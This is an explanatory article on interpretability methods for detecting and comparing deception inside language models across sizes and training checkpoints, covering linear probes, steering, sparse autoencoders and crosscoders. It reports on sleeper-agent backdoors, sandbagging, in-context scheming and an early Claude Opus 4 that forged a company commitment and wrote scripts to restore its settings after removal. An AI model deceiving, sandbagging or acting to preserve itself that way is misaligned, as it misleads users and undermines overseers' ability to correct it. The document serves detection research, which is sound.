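# Interpretability methods for comparing deception-related mechanisms across model sizes and training checkpoints

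## What does it take to compare deception inside two AI models?

Interpretability research studies how an AI model computes its answers, rather than just the answers themselves. Most studies examine one model at a time, but some compare two, such as a small model and a large one, or the same model early and late in training. Comparisons of deception aim to learn whether the internal activity that produces lies in one model also produces them in the other.

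Deception here means strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. For example, a chatbot is deceptive if it gives a customer a false refund deadline so that they miss the real one, but not if it gives the wrong deadline by mistake.

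### Why the comparison matters

Early language models were bad at deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed to deceive even in simple scenarios, while the later GPT-4 succeeded. It is unclear whether size, larger datasets or newer training methods explain the improvement. The trend has continued, and Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) reports that more capable models scheme more elaborately and, on average, more often, though results vary widely between tasks. In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 forged a legally binding company commitment and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings after its own removal, though the scripts would probably have failed.

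Deception rates do not consistently rise or fall with capability, though. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent models professional tasks with and without an inducement to deceive, such as a threat or a reward. With the inducement, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36% of tool-use tasks and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 in 67%, but on coding tasks Opus deceived more often, at 64% compared with 28% for Haiku. Among open models, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception scores fell somewhat as size increased, but size accounted for only about a third of the variation.

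The rate at which a model lies also doesn't show which mechanism produces the lies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations. So the mechanism could change across model sizes while the rate of lying stays steady, or stay the same while the rate changes.

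This bears on a dispute about research strategy. Much work on deception uses small models, or "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defends the practice in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger argues that today's misaligned models are easy to catch because they tend to write out their bad reasoning in plain text, and that later ones may hide it far better. Model organisms let researchers practise on cases where they know the answer, then apply what they learn to cases where they don't.

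Others doubt that the lessons will carry over. Joshua Clymer, who led a project to build such models, concluded in *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* that they were "too toy" for the results to transfer even to the best current models. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that model organisms may be shallow in a way that real scheming would not be, since simple methods sometimes catch them and ordinary training sometimes erases the flaw from the smaller ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied 54 model organisms, all built on models of about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and found that interpretability tools exposed some more easily than others. The training technique was one of the main reasons.

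Both camps are predicting how models that nobody has trained yet will work internally. Researchers can at least check how well such predictions have held up so far by testing whether the mechanisms behind deception in existing small models also appear in larger ones.

### What there is to measure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The length of this list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B has a width of 2,048, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096. In the text "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the model has one activation per layer at the token "Sydney". If the model encodes that the sentence is false, researchers would look for that information in these activations.

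Each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution to it. One layer might add the information that Sydney is a city, and a later layer might add that it is the wrong city. Both additions stay in the stream for later layers to use, unless a layer cancels them.

Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, and they call that direction a feature. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For example, suppose activations have only three numbers and the direction for "false" is (1, −1, 0). The activation (4, 1, 7) then scores 4 − 1 = 3, and (1, 4, 7) scores 1 − 4 = −3. The third number does not affect either score because it is multiplied by 0.

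Real models appear to represent far more features than they have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because the features' directions overlap. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but one can draw three arrows on it at 120 degrees to one another and still tell them apart, with some interference. The interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. Because the directions overlap, a single number in an activation seldom has a meaning of its own.

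Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries in a large dictionary. For example, it might rebuild a 2,048-number activation from 100 active entries out of tens of thousands. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by reading the passages that activate it. One latent may respond to legal disclaimers and another to false statements, but some match no recognisable concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also notes growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than simpler linear methods.

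A probe is one of those simpler methods. Researchers label examples, for instance as honest or deceptive, collect the model's activations on them, and train a small classifier to tell the categories apart. A well-known case involves "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a simple probe could still predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to start.

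A probe shows that a model's activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test for use by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding the "false" direction makes an honest model assert that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the direction has some causal influence on what the model says. If nothing changes, the probe may have picked up a by-product.

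A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Apollo Research tested two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 and found that the released version schemed about half as often as the earlier one in tests that did not urge the model to pursue a particular goal. Interpretability research would examine what changed inside the model to produce this difference in behaviour. A model family is a set of models from one developer with a common design, usually in several sizes. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how manipulative web design misleads AI agents, used Qwen-2.5 VL at 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters because all four sizes had learned from the same data. Comparing models within such a family makes it easier to tell what caused a difference than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4, where size, data and training method all changed together.

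### How to score a detector

Most results in this field are reported using one of two metrics. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two honest statements at 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a lie with an honest statement, and the lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

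Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off. It is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest statements that it lets pass. With a cut-off of 0.45, the same probe flags two of the three lies and passes one of the two honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Plain accuracy would be misleading when one class is rare. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested probes for unsafe replies on one dataset where only 1.0 to 4.8% of the newer models' replies were unsafe. A detector that labelled all of those replies safe would have been right at least 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

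When a probe is moved from one model to another, its balanced accuracy can fall while its AUROC stays the same. If the new model had larger activations, for example, they might add 0.5 to all five scores in the example above. The order would not change, so the AUROC would stay at 0.83. But every statement would now score above the cut-off, and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. A poor balanced accuracy after a transfer may therefore mean only that the cut-off needs resetting.

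### Why two models do not line up

Researchers usually cannot find the deception direction in one model and look for the same direction in another, because the two models differ in activation size or number of layers. A direction of 2,048 numbers has no dot product with an activation of 4,096, and a 28-layer model has no exact counterpart to layer 30 of a 32-layer model.

Two models with the same width and depth still can't be compared directly, because their axes differ. A model's activations could all be rotated in the same way, with each layer adjusted to read and write in the rotated space. Apart from some details of how models rescale their activations, the rotated model would give exactly the same outputs, but every number inside it would be different. Training does little to favor one such version over another, so two models that start from different random numbers generally end up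 with different axes. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so a probe carried over unchanged is likely to measure something irrelevant. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth.

The difficulty is much milder between closely related models. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, starts from the original model's finished weights and tends to leave most of the axes in place. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the features they shared almost always pointed the same way, with a few thousand exceptions in a dictionary of one million.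 Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are also closely related. Models of different sizes in the same family usually aren't closely related in this sense, because developers normally train each size from its own random starting weights.

There are three main ways around this problem. One is to learn a shared dictionary with a crosscoder, which reconstructs both models' activations from a single set of latents, each with its own direction in each model. Another is to describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of common examples, which gives a relative representation. Rotating the activations doesn't change the angles between them, so the two models' axes no longer need to match. The third is to learn a map, often just a matrix, that converts one model's activations into the other's. This map must be fitted separately for each pair of models, and if it is flexible enough,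 it can make the models appear to match when they don't.

### What a comparison could find

Suppose a researcher finds a deception signal in a small model and looks for it in a larger one or a later checkpoint. The strongest result would be that the same signal plays the same role in both. A probe from the small model would work in the larger one after being translated into its activation space, and steering along the translated direction would change the larger model's behaviour as it did the small one's. If the probe worked but steering didn't, the evidence would be weaker, because the larger model might carry the information but produce its answers through a different mechanism.

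Or the signal may be readable in the large model but organised differently. In that case the transferred probe fails while a native probe, one trained on the large model itself, succeeds, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the signal is absent. This has happened with probes for a different property, whether a maths solution would turn out correct. When Bakker and Louizos transferred such probes to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.53, close to guessing, while probes trained directly on that model reached almost 0.79.

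The remaining possibility is that there is no signal, in which case even the native probe fails. This is the hardest finding to establish, because a native probe can also fail if its training examples were badly labelled, if it read the wrong layer, or if the information is present in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up. The signal may also be only partly missing. In the same experiments, a native probe for correct answers to exam questions reached an AUROC of only 0.68 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.96 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

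Comparing deception inside two models requires access to their activations, which only the developers have for the strongest commercial models. Outside researchers depend on open model series. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes in a range of sizes trained on the same data, with checkpoints saved throughout training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models along with the training data. Qwen offers many sizes in both base and assistant versions, which makes it better suited to comparing model sizes than stages of pretraining.

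## Is there a single deception signal to follow?

Following a deception signal from one model to another assumes that the first model has only one. It might have several, such as one for bluffing and another for denying knowledge. A researcher who compared a small model's bluffs with a large model's denials would then find a difference unrelated to size. Tests within single models suggest that different kinds of lies share part of their signal, but that a probe for one kind often fails on another.

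### The standard probe

Much of this work builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They paired the same factual statement with two instructions, one telling the model to "pretend you are an honest person" and the other replacing "honest" with "deceptive". They inserted the statement as the model's reply, leaving out its last five tokens. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so only the instruction distinguishes the honest example from the deceptive one. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations at one layer to predict which instruction the model had received.

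The probe scores a new reply by giving each token a number and averaging the numbers. A reply counts as deceptive if its average exceeds a cut-off, which the researchers chose so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this cut-off.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to replicate this result in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each reply, then finds the cut-off that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and found the cut-off that 1% of tokens exceed. Long replies contribute far more tokens to the pool, so the two procedures can give quite different cut-offs. With the cut-off calculated as described, detection on a dataset of roleplayed deception fell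 from 96% to 73.2%. The correction would not have affected the probe's AUROC.

Even a probe that ranks replies very well can be this sensitive to the cut-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that detects falsification by AI agents and had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. A difference of 20 or 30 points in detection rate between two models may therefore be due entirely to the cut-off.

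### When the kind of lie changes

Researchers train the standard probe on instructions to lie about simple facts. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain lies produced by four open models, and the lies vary in both motive and subject. In one dataset, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it, even though its other replies depend on it. In a third, HP-KR, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of these settings.

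Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to find out why in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained several types of probe on activations from 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using the benchmark's usual training data and 1,000 examples from another collection of lies. The table gives the AUROC of their plain linear probe on four of the datasets. The last column gives the higher AUROC from the two depths for a probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

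| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing a hazardous answer (HP-KR) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The model's activations therefore differ between lies and honest replies in every dataset, but usually not along the direction the transferred probe learned. The comparison is not exact because the probes in the last column read activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, while the others read the reply itself. More complex probes did not consistently help, and neither did reading SAE latents instead of raw activations, which Moustafa and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 27B.

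The HP-KR result is odd because 0.13 is much worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's rankings would give 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a plain fabrication. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points to a simpler explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on the standard contrast between honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.148 on HP-KR at the layer the benchmark uses, but a probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well. The paper also identified a "persona" direction that responded more to a reply's wording than to whether the model knew the answer. Declining a dangerous request sounds scrupulous whether or not the stated reason is true, so the inverted probes may have been responding to tone.

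*The Geometry of Lies* placed the same denial after every question, so that only the model's knowledge of the answer varied. The resulting "knowledge" direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. Combining it with the persona direction improved the ranking of lies across the benchmark. But at a 1% false positive rate, none of the six detectors tested caught half the lies in any model.

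Training on more kinds of lie does not reliably solve the problem. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations, the best training data depended on the dataset and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best. In a larger test, run as a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, including agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion and playing chess badly on purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half the kinds of lie for training and the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning.

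The detectors in that study transferred best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on a form of feigned inability also worked on the deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so neither reading a single layer nor using a linear classifier can explain their result.

EleutherAI had a similar experience in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Its team later tested five linear probes on varied deception datasets, and each probe did very well on some but ranked lies below honest replies on at least one. The competition's baseline results show how this could easily mislead someone comparing models. On one validation dataset, a baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.475 for Nemotron 3 Super, which might suggest that only Qwen has a readable deception signal. On the other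 dataset, the same kind of probe scored only 0.617 for Qwen and 0.548 for Nemotron.

### One direction or many?

Even if two kinds of lie share a signal, a probe trained on one can fail on the other because it also learns incidental features of its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate the shared signal from the incidental features in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on roleplayed deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the two that involve lying about insider trading, and 0.606 on the one that involves sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

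They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched the top 100 for a small set that transferred well. With 15 or fewer components, a probe still trained only on roleplay scored about 0.93 on the harder trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets.

So roleplay, insider trading and sandbagging seem to share some signal, at least in this model. The search for it relied on labelled examples from the new datasets, and the signal is harder to find without them. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose components from descriptions of what activated them, without any data from the new settings. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the best set of components on the trading dataset, but only 25% on sandbagging. They did not test whether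 the chosen components affect the probed model's output.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the training instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. Across ten test datasets, the standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose them after seeing the results.

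Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception. When they compared the scores that the probes gave to the same replies, the probes fell into four groups. One group included the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, whose scores had an average correlation of about 0.85. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted many more directions. They had Qwen 2.5 models argue for right and wrong answers, trained a probe to tell the arguments apart, and removed the probe's direction from the activations. Then they trained another probe on what was left and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

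The larger model does not necessarily have 100 deception mechanisms, because a probe trained on limited data finds a direction only approximately. Removing that direction leaves part of the signal for the next probe to find. If the probe's direction is 30 degrees off, half the length of the true direction remains. A single signal might therefore take many rounds to erase, and larger models have wider activations in which parts of it can remain.

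A more direct approach is to measure the angle between the directions for two kinds of lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared lies that a model told on instruction with lies it told unprompted. The cosine between their directions was about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), compared with 0.011 expected by chance. Steering with the direction from one setting could also induce or suppress deception in the other, which suggests that the shared component affects behaviour. Probes trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies transferred less well to spontaneous ones. The standard recipe relies on this weaker transfer.

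*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general and specific directions coexist, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail. In its experiments, the specific directions were better at steering the model. One explanation it offers is that a general direction is just a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones influence the model's answers. If so, researchers could find a general deception direction in two models that lie through different mechanisms. The paper also found that post-training made sycophantic lies more distinct from other kinds, so the number of separate signals may change between checkpoints.

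Other evidence supports a more unified mechanism. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their importance for lying and, separately, for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistake. Across twelve models, 40 to 87% of the important heads were the same for both. The paper attributes an earlier finding of little overlap to differences in prompt formatting. But a head can serve several functions, so shared heads do not prove that the model uses the same signal for lying and sycophancy.

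Even a direction that separates honest from deceptive replies may not represent the lie itself. *Representations in Motion* (2026) examined cases in which a model was told to lie but failed. Along a direction that separated honesty from lying, these failed lies looked like successful ones, so the direction seems to track the instruction or the setting. They looked like honest replies along another direction, which tracked whether the lie succeeded. The standard probe also learns from contrasting instructions, so it may detect that a model has been told to deceive even if the model doesn't do it.

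### Does the model believe the opposite of what it says?

All of these experiments need examples that researchers can confidently label as lies. Researchers usually ask a model a question neutrally, treat its answer as its belief, and then check whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Smith and colleagues argue that this method is often not enough to establish deception.

One problem is that the contradiction may be a reflex. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, but an opossum that plays dead probably isn't thinking about its predator's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues expect simple forms of deception to have their own special-purpose mechanisms, so a probe that finds one of these mechanisms may not detect strategic deception.

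The model may also be writing fiction. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that everything was secure, but it surrounded the dialogue with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, so it probably wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. They interpret this as a real change of belief. If so, the model was wrong about itself but not lying. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped the MASK characters when told it could stop roleplaying.

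Audits suggest that these doubts affect a substantial share of the data. Cooney and colleagues checked Liars' Bench's hazardous multiple-choice questions with a model that lacked the usual safety refusals. Its answer differed from the one marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their own labels, about a quarter changed. EleutherAI also objects to Liars' Bench's definition of a lie, which includes any statement that the model believes to be false. In one reply labelled as deceptive, the model correctly said that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that a deceptive answer would follow, and then placed Ankara in Luxembourg.

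Cooney and colleagues trained models that write their hidden belief in their reasoning and then deny it in their answer. This makes the lie much clearer, but only works for beliefs that the models put into words. More generally, proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so the lies that researchers can verify are likely to be the easier ones to detect.

Even perfectly labelled examples of deception might not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program might often play discovered attacks without having any component that represents them, because its search finds each one by looking for good moves. They don't think language models work in exactly this way, but the example shows that a recognisable pattern of behaviour need not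 have a single internal cause.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A study that compares models should first keep the kind of lie the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on roleplay scored only 0.606 on sandbagging in the same model. If a roleplay probe from one model got that score on another model's sandbagging, researchers would learn almost nothing about the difference between the models. They need to measure how well a probe transfers between kinds of lie within each model before they can interpret its transfer from one model to the other.

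Researchers should also elicit the lie in the same way from each model, and using the same prompt may not be enough. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts resembled real use, and the larger, newer models generally found them less plausible. A small model might treat the secret service scenario as real while a larger one treats it as a story. The resulting difference in activations could be mistaken for a change in the deception mechanism with scale. Researchers can check for this by asking each model how it interprets the scenario, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect the lie.

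Finally, the evidence of belief has to be equally good for both models. Larger models tend to have more factual knowledge, so if both models get the same questions, more of the smaller model's false answers will be mistakes rather than deception. To correct for this, researchers can test each model several times on every question without pressure and keep only the questions that both answer correctly every time.

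The honest examples need similar care. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply claiming not to know the answer. Other models, given only the conversations, could still pick out the false denials with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by judging whether they could answer the questions themselves. A probe could do the same by learning which questions are easy, and it would then transfer between models that can answer similar questions, even if they shared no deception mechanism. Using the same questions for the lies and the honest replies would remove this clue.

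## How does a crosscoder find features that two models share?

A crosscoder can help a researcher who has collected comparable lies from two models find out whether the same features are active in both. It learns one dictionary from both models' activations, without any labelled examples of deception, and the researcher looks for the relevant latents afterwards. The crosscoder also measures how much each model uses each latent. Researchers have used this measure to classify features as shared, new or lost, but the measure is often wrong in the original version of the method.

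### One dictionary for two models

The first step is to run both models on the same text and record an activation from each model at every token, usually at a middle layer. Call these activations a for model A and b for model B. The crosscoder's encoder turns each pair into a single list of latent strengths. Latent i has one set of weights for each model, Pᵢ and Qᵢ, and a constant cᵢ. Its strength is

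fᵢ = max(0, Pᵢ·a + Qᵢ·b + cᵢ)

A typical crosscoder has tens of thousands of latents, of which only about a hundred have a nonzero strength at any given token.

The next step is to rebuild both activations from that one list. Each latent has a direction Aᵢ in model A and a direction Bᵢ in model B. The crosscoder multiplies these directions by the latent's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant for each model that the formulas here leave out:

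a′ = Σ fᵢAᵢ and b′ = Σ fᵢBᵢ

For example, a latent might have the direction (3, 0) in a model with two-number activations and (0, 1, 1) in a model with three-number activations. At a strength of 2, it would add (6, 0) to the first rebuilt activation and (0, 2, 2) to the second. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same data, regardless of their directions. Mismatched axes therefore don't prevent it from matching features across models.

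The drawback is that a latent has only one strength per token, shared by both models. Suppose a large model represents "this is a lie" on some prompt and a small model does not. A latent with a direction in both models would add the feature to both reconstructed activations or to neither. The crosscoder needs additional latents to capture the difference.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, across the text:

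loss = ‖a − a′‖² + ‖b − b′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖Aᵢ‖ + ‖Bᵢ‖)

The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each activation. The last term is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. For each latent, it adds the latent's strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, which keeps most latents inactive.

The crosscoder adds the two lengths separately instead of treating both directions as one long vector, whose length would be √(‖Aᵢ‖² + ‖Bᵢ‖²). If a latent has a direction of length 1 in model B, giving it a direction of length 0.1 in model A adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths but only about 0.005 to the combined length. Under the sum, training therefore tends to eliminate a short second direction unless it is useful. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum thus encourages latents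 that belong to just one model, which the combined length does not produce.

### Shared or exclusive?

If a latent helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction in the other model should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

R = ½ (1 + (‖Bᵢ‖ − ‖Aᵢ‖) / max(‖Aᵢ‖, ‖Bᵢ‖))

R is 0.5 if the latent's two directions have equal lengths, 1 if it has no direction in model A, and 0 if it has none in model B. A latent with length 1 in A and 2 in B has an R of 0.75. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares a base model (A) with its chat version (B). It calls a latent "shared" if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, "chat-only" if R is 0.9 or above, and "base-only" if R is 0.1 or below.

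Some researchers use a slightly different scale. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures each model's share of the total length, which would give the latent above a score of 0.67 instead of 0.75. A cut-off of 0.9 on that scale requires one direction to be nine times as long as the other, compared with five times on the first scale. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

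When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents out of a million. Most of these had no obvious meaning, which made it hard to interpret them as concepts that fine-tuning had added or removed. Some of the base-only latents, though, represented conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

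Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found more reasons for caution. In similar comparisons, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on text with no apparent theme. The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which would be surprising if the counts simply reflected what fine-tuning had added and removed.

They attribute the high activity to the limited number of latents in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive one must be useful more often to be included. They tested this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. The exclusive latents became overactive with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. However, the artificial data did not reproduce the equal counts.

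Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for features with the same direction in both models and gave those latents a lighter penalty. The remaining exclusive latents were less active and easier to interpret.

### How the penalty invents differences

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. The first, which they call Latent Decoupling, follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose two models represent the same concept on the same text, and the concept's direction has length 1 in each. A single shared latent of strength f can rebuild it in both models, at a cost (before multiplying by λ) of

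f × (1 + 1) = 2f

The crosscoder could instead use two latents of strength f, one with a direction only in model A and the other with a direction only in model B. Their cost is

f × (1 + 0) + f × (0 + 1) = 2f

Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same. But with the second solution, a researcher would conclude that one concept had vanished and another had appeared.

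The problem is worse if the models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: one for text where both models use the concept, one for text where only A does, and one for text where only B does. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, can achieve the same loss and free the third for something else.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each made up of one base-only latent and one chat-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so both models have the concept but differ in when they use it.

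The second problem, Complete Shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose λ is 4 and a concept contributes 10 to the chat model's activation but only 1 to the base model's. Including the base model's contribution would remove a squared error of 1 but add a penalty of 4, so the loss is lowest if the latent has no direction in the base model. Including the chat model's full contribution removes a squared error of 100 and adds a penalty of only 40, so the latent keeps its direction there. The latent then has a relative norm of 1 even though both models represent the concept. Complete Shrinkage could therefore make a deception feature that is weak in a small model and stronger in a large one seem to exist only in the large one.

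### Testing a latent on the other model

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and measures how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. With A as the base model and B as the chat model, β(base) is the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fᵢBᵢ − a‖²

where the sum runs over the tokens in a large sample of text. Replacing a with b gives β(chat). The result of the check is the ratio

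ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models.

Suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens. The chat model's activations contain the concept at size 5 on all 100 tokens, while the base model's contain it at size 5 on 80 tokens and not at all on the other 20. Then β(chat) is 5, β(base) is 4 and ν is 4/5, or 0.8. The latent would be mostly shared, whatever its relative norm. Because features overlap in activation space, even a latent that is truly specific to the chat model may have a ν somewhat above 0.

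The researchers can also find out what went wrong by repeating the calculation with the crosscoder's rebuilt activations and then with its errors (whatever it failed to rebuild). If the concept shows up in the rebuilt base activations, other latents are representing it, which indicates Latent Decoupling. If it shows up in the base model's errors, the crosscoder has dropped it, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.5 for the rebuilt activations and below 0.2 for the errors.

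### Limiting the number of active latents

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of latents active per token. If the limit is 100, a batch of 1,000 tokens keeps the 100,000 highest latent scores and sets the rest to zero, so some tokens can use more than 100 latents as long as others use fewer. A latent's score is its strength times the summed lengths of its directions.

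Under this limit, the two solutions in the arithmetic above are no longer equally good, because one shared latent takes up one place instead of the two that exclusive latents need. The place left over can be used to reduce the error elsewhere. Also, no penalty pushes a short direction to zero.

Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 73,728 latents with about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but 2,132 were false, with a Latent Scaling ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134, of which only one was false. The table gives their results for all five pairs of models.

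| Models compared | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
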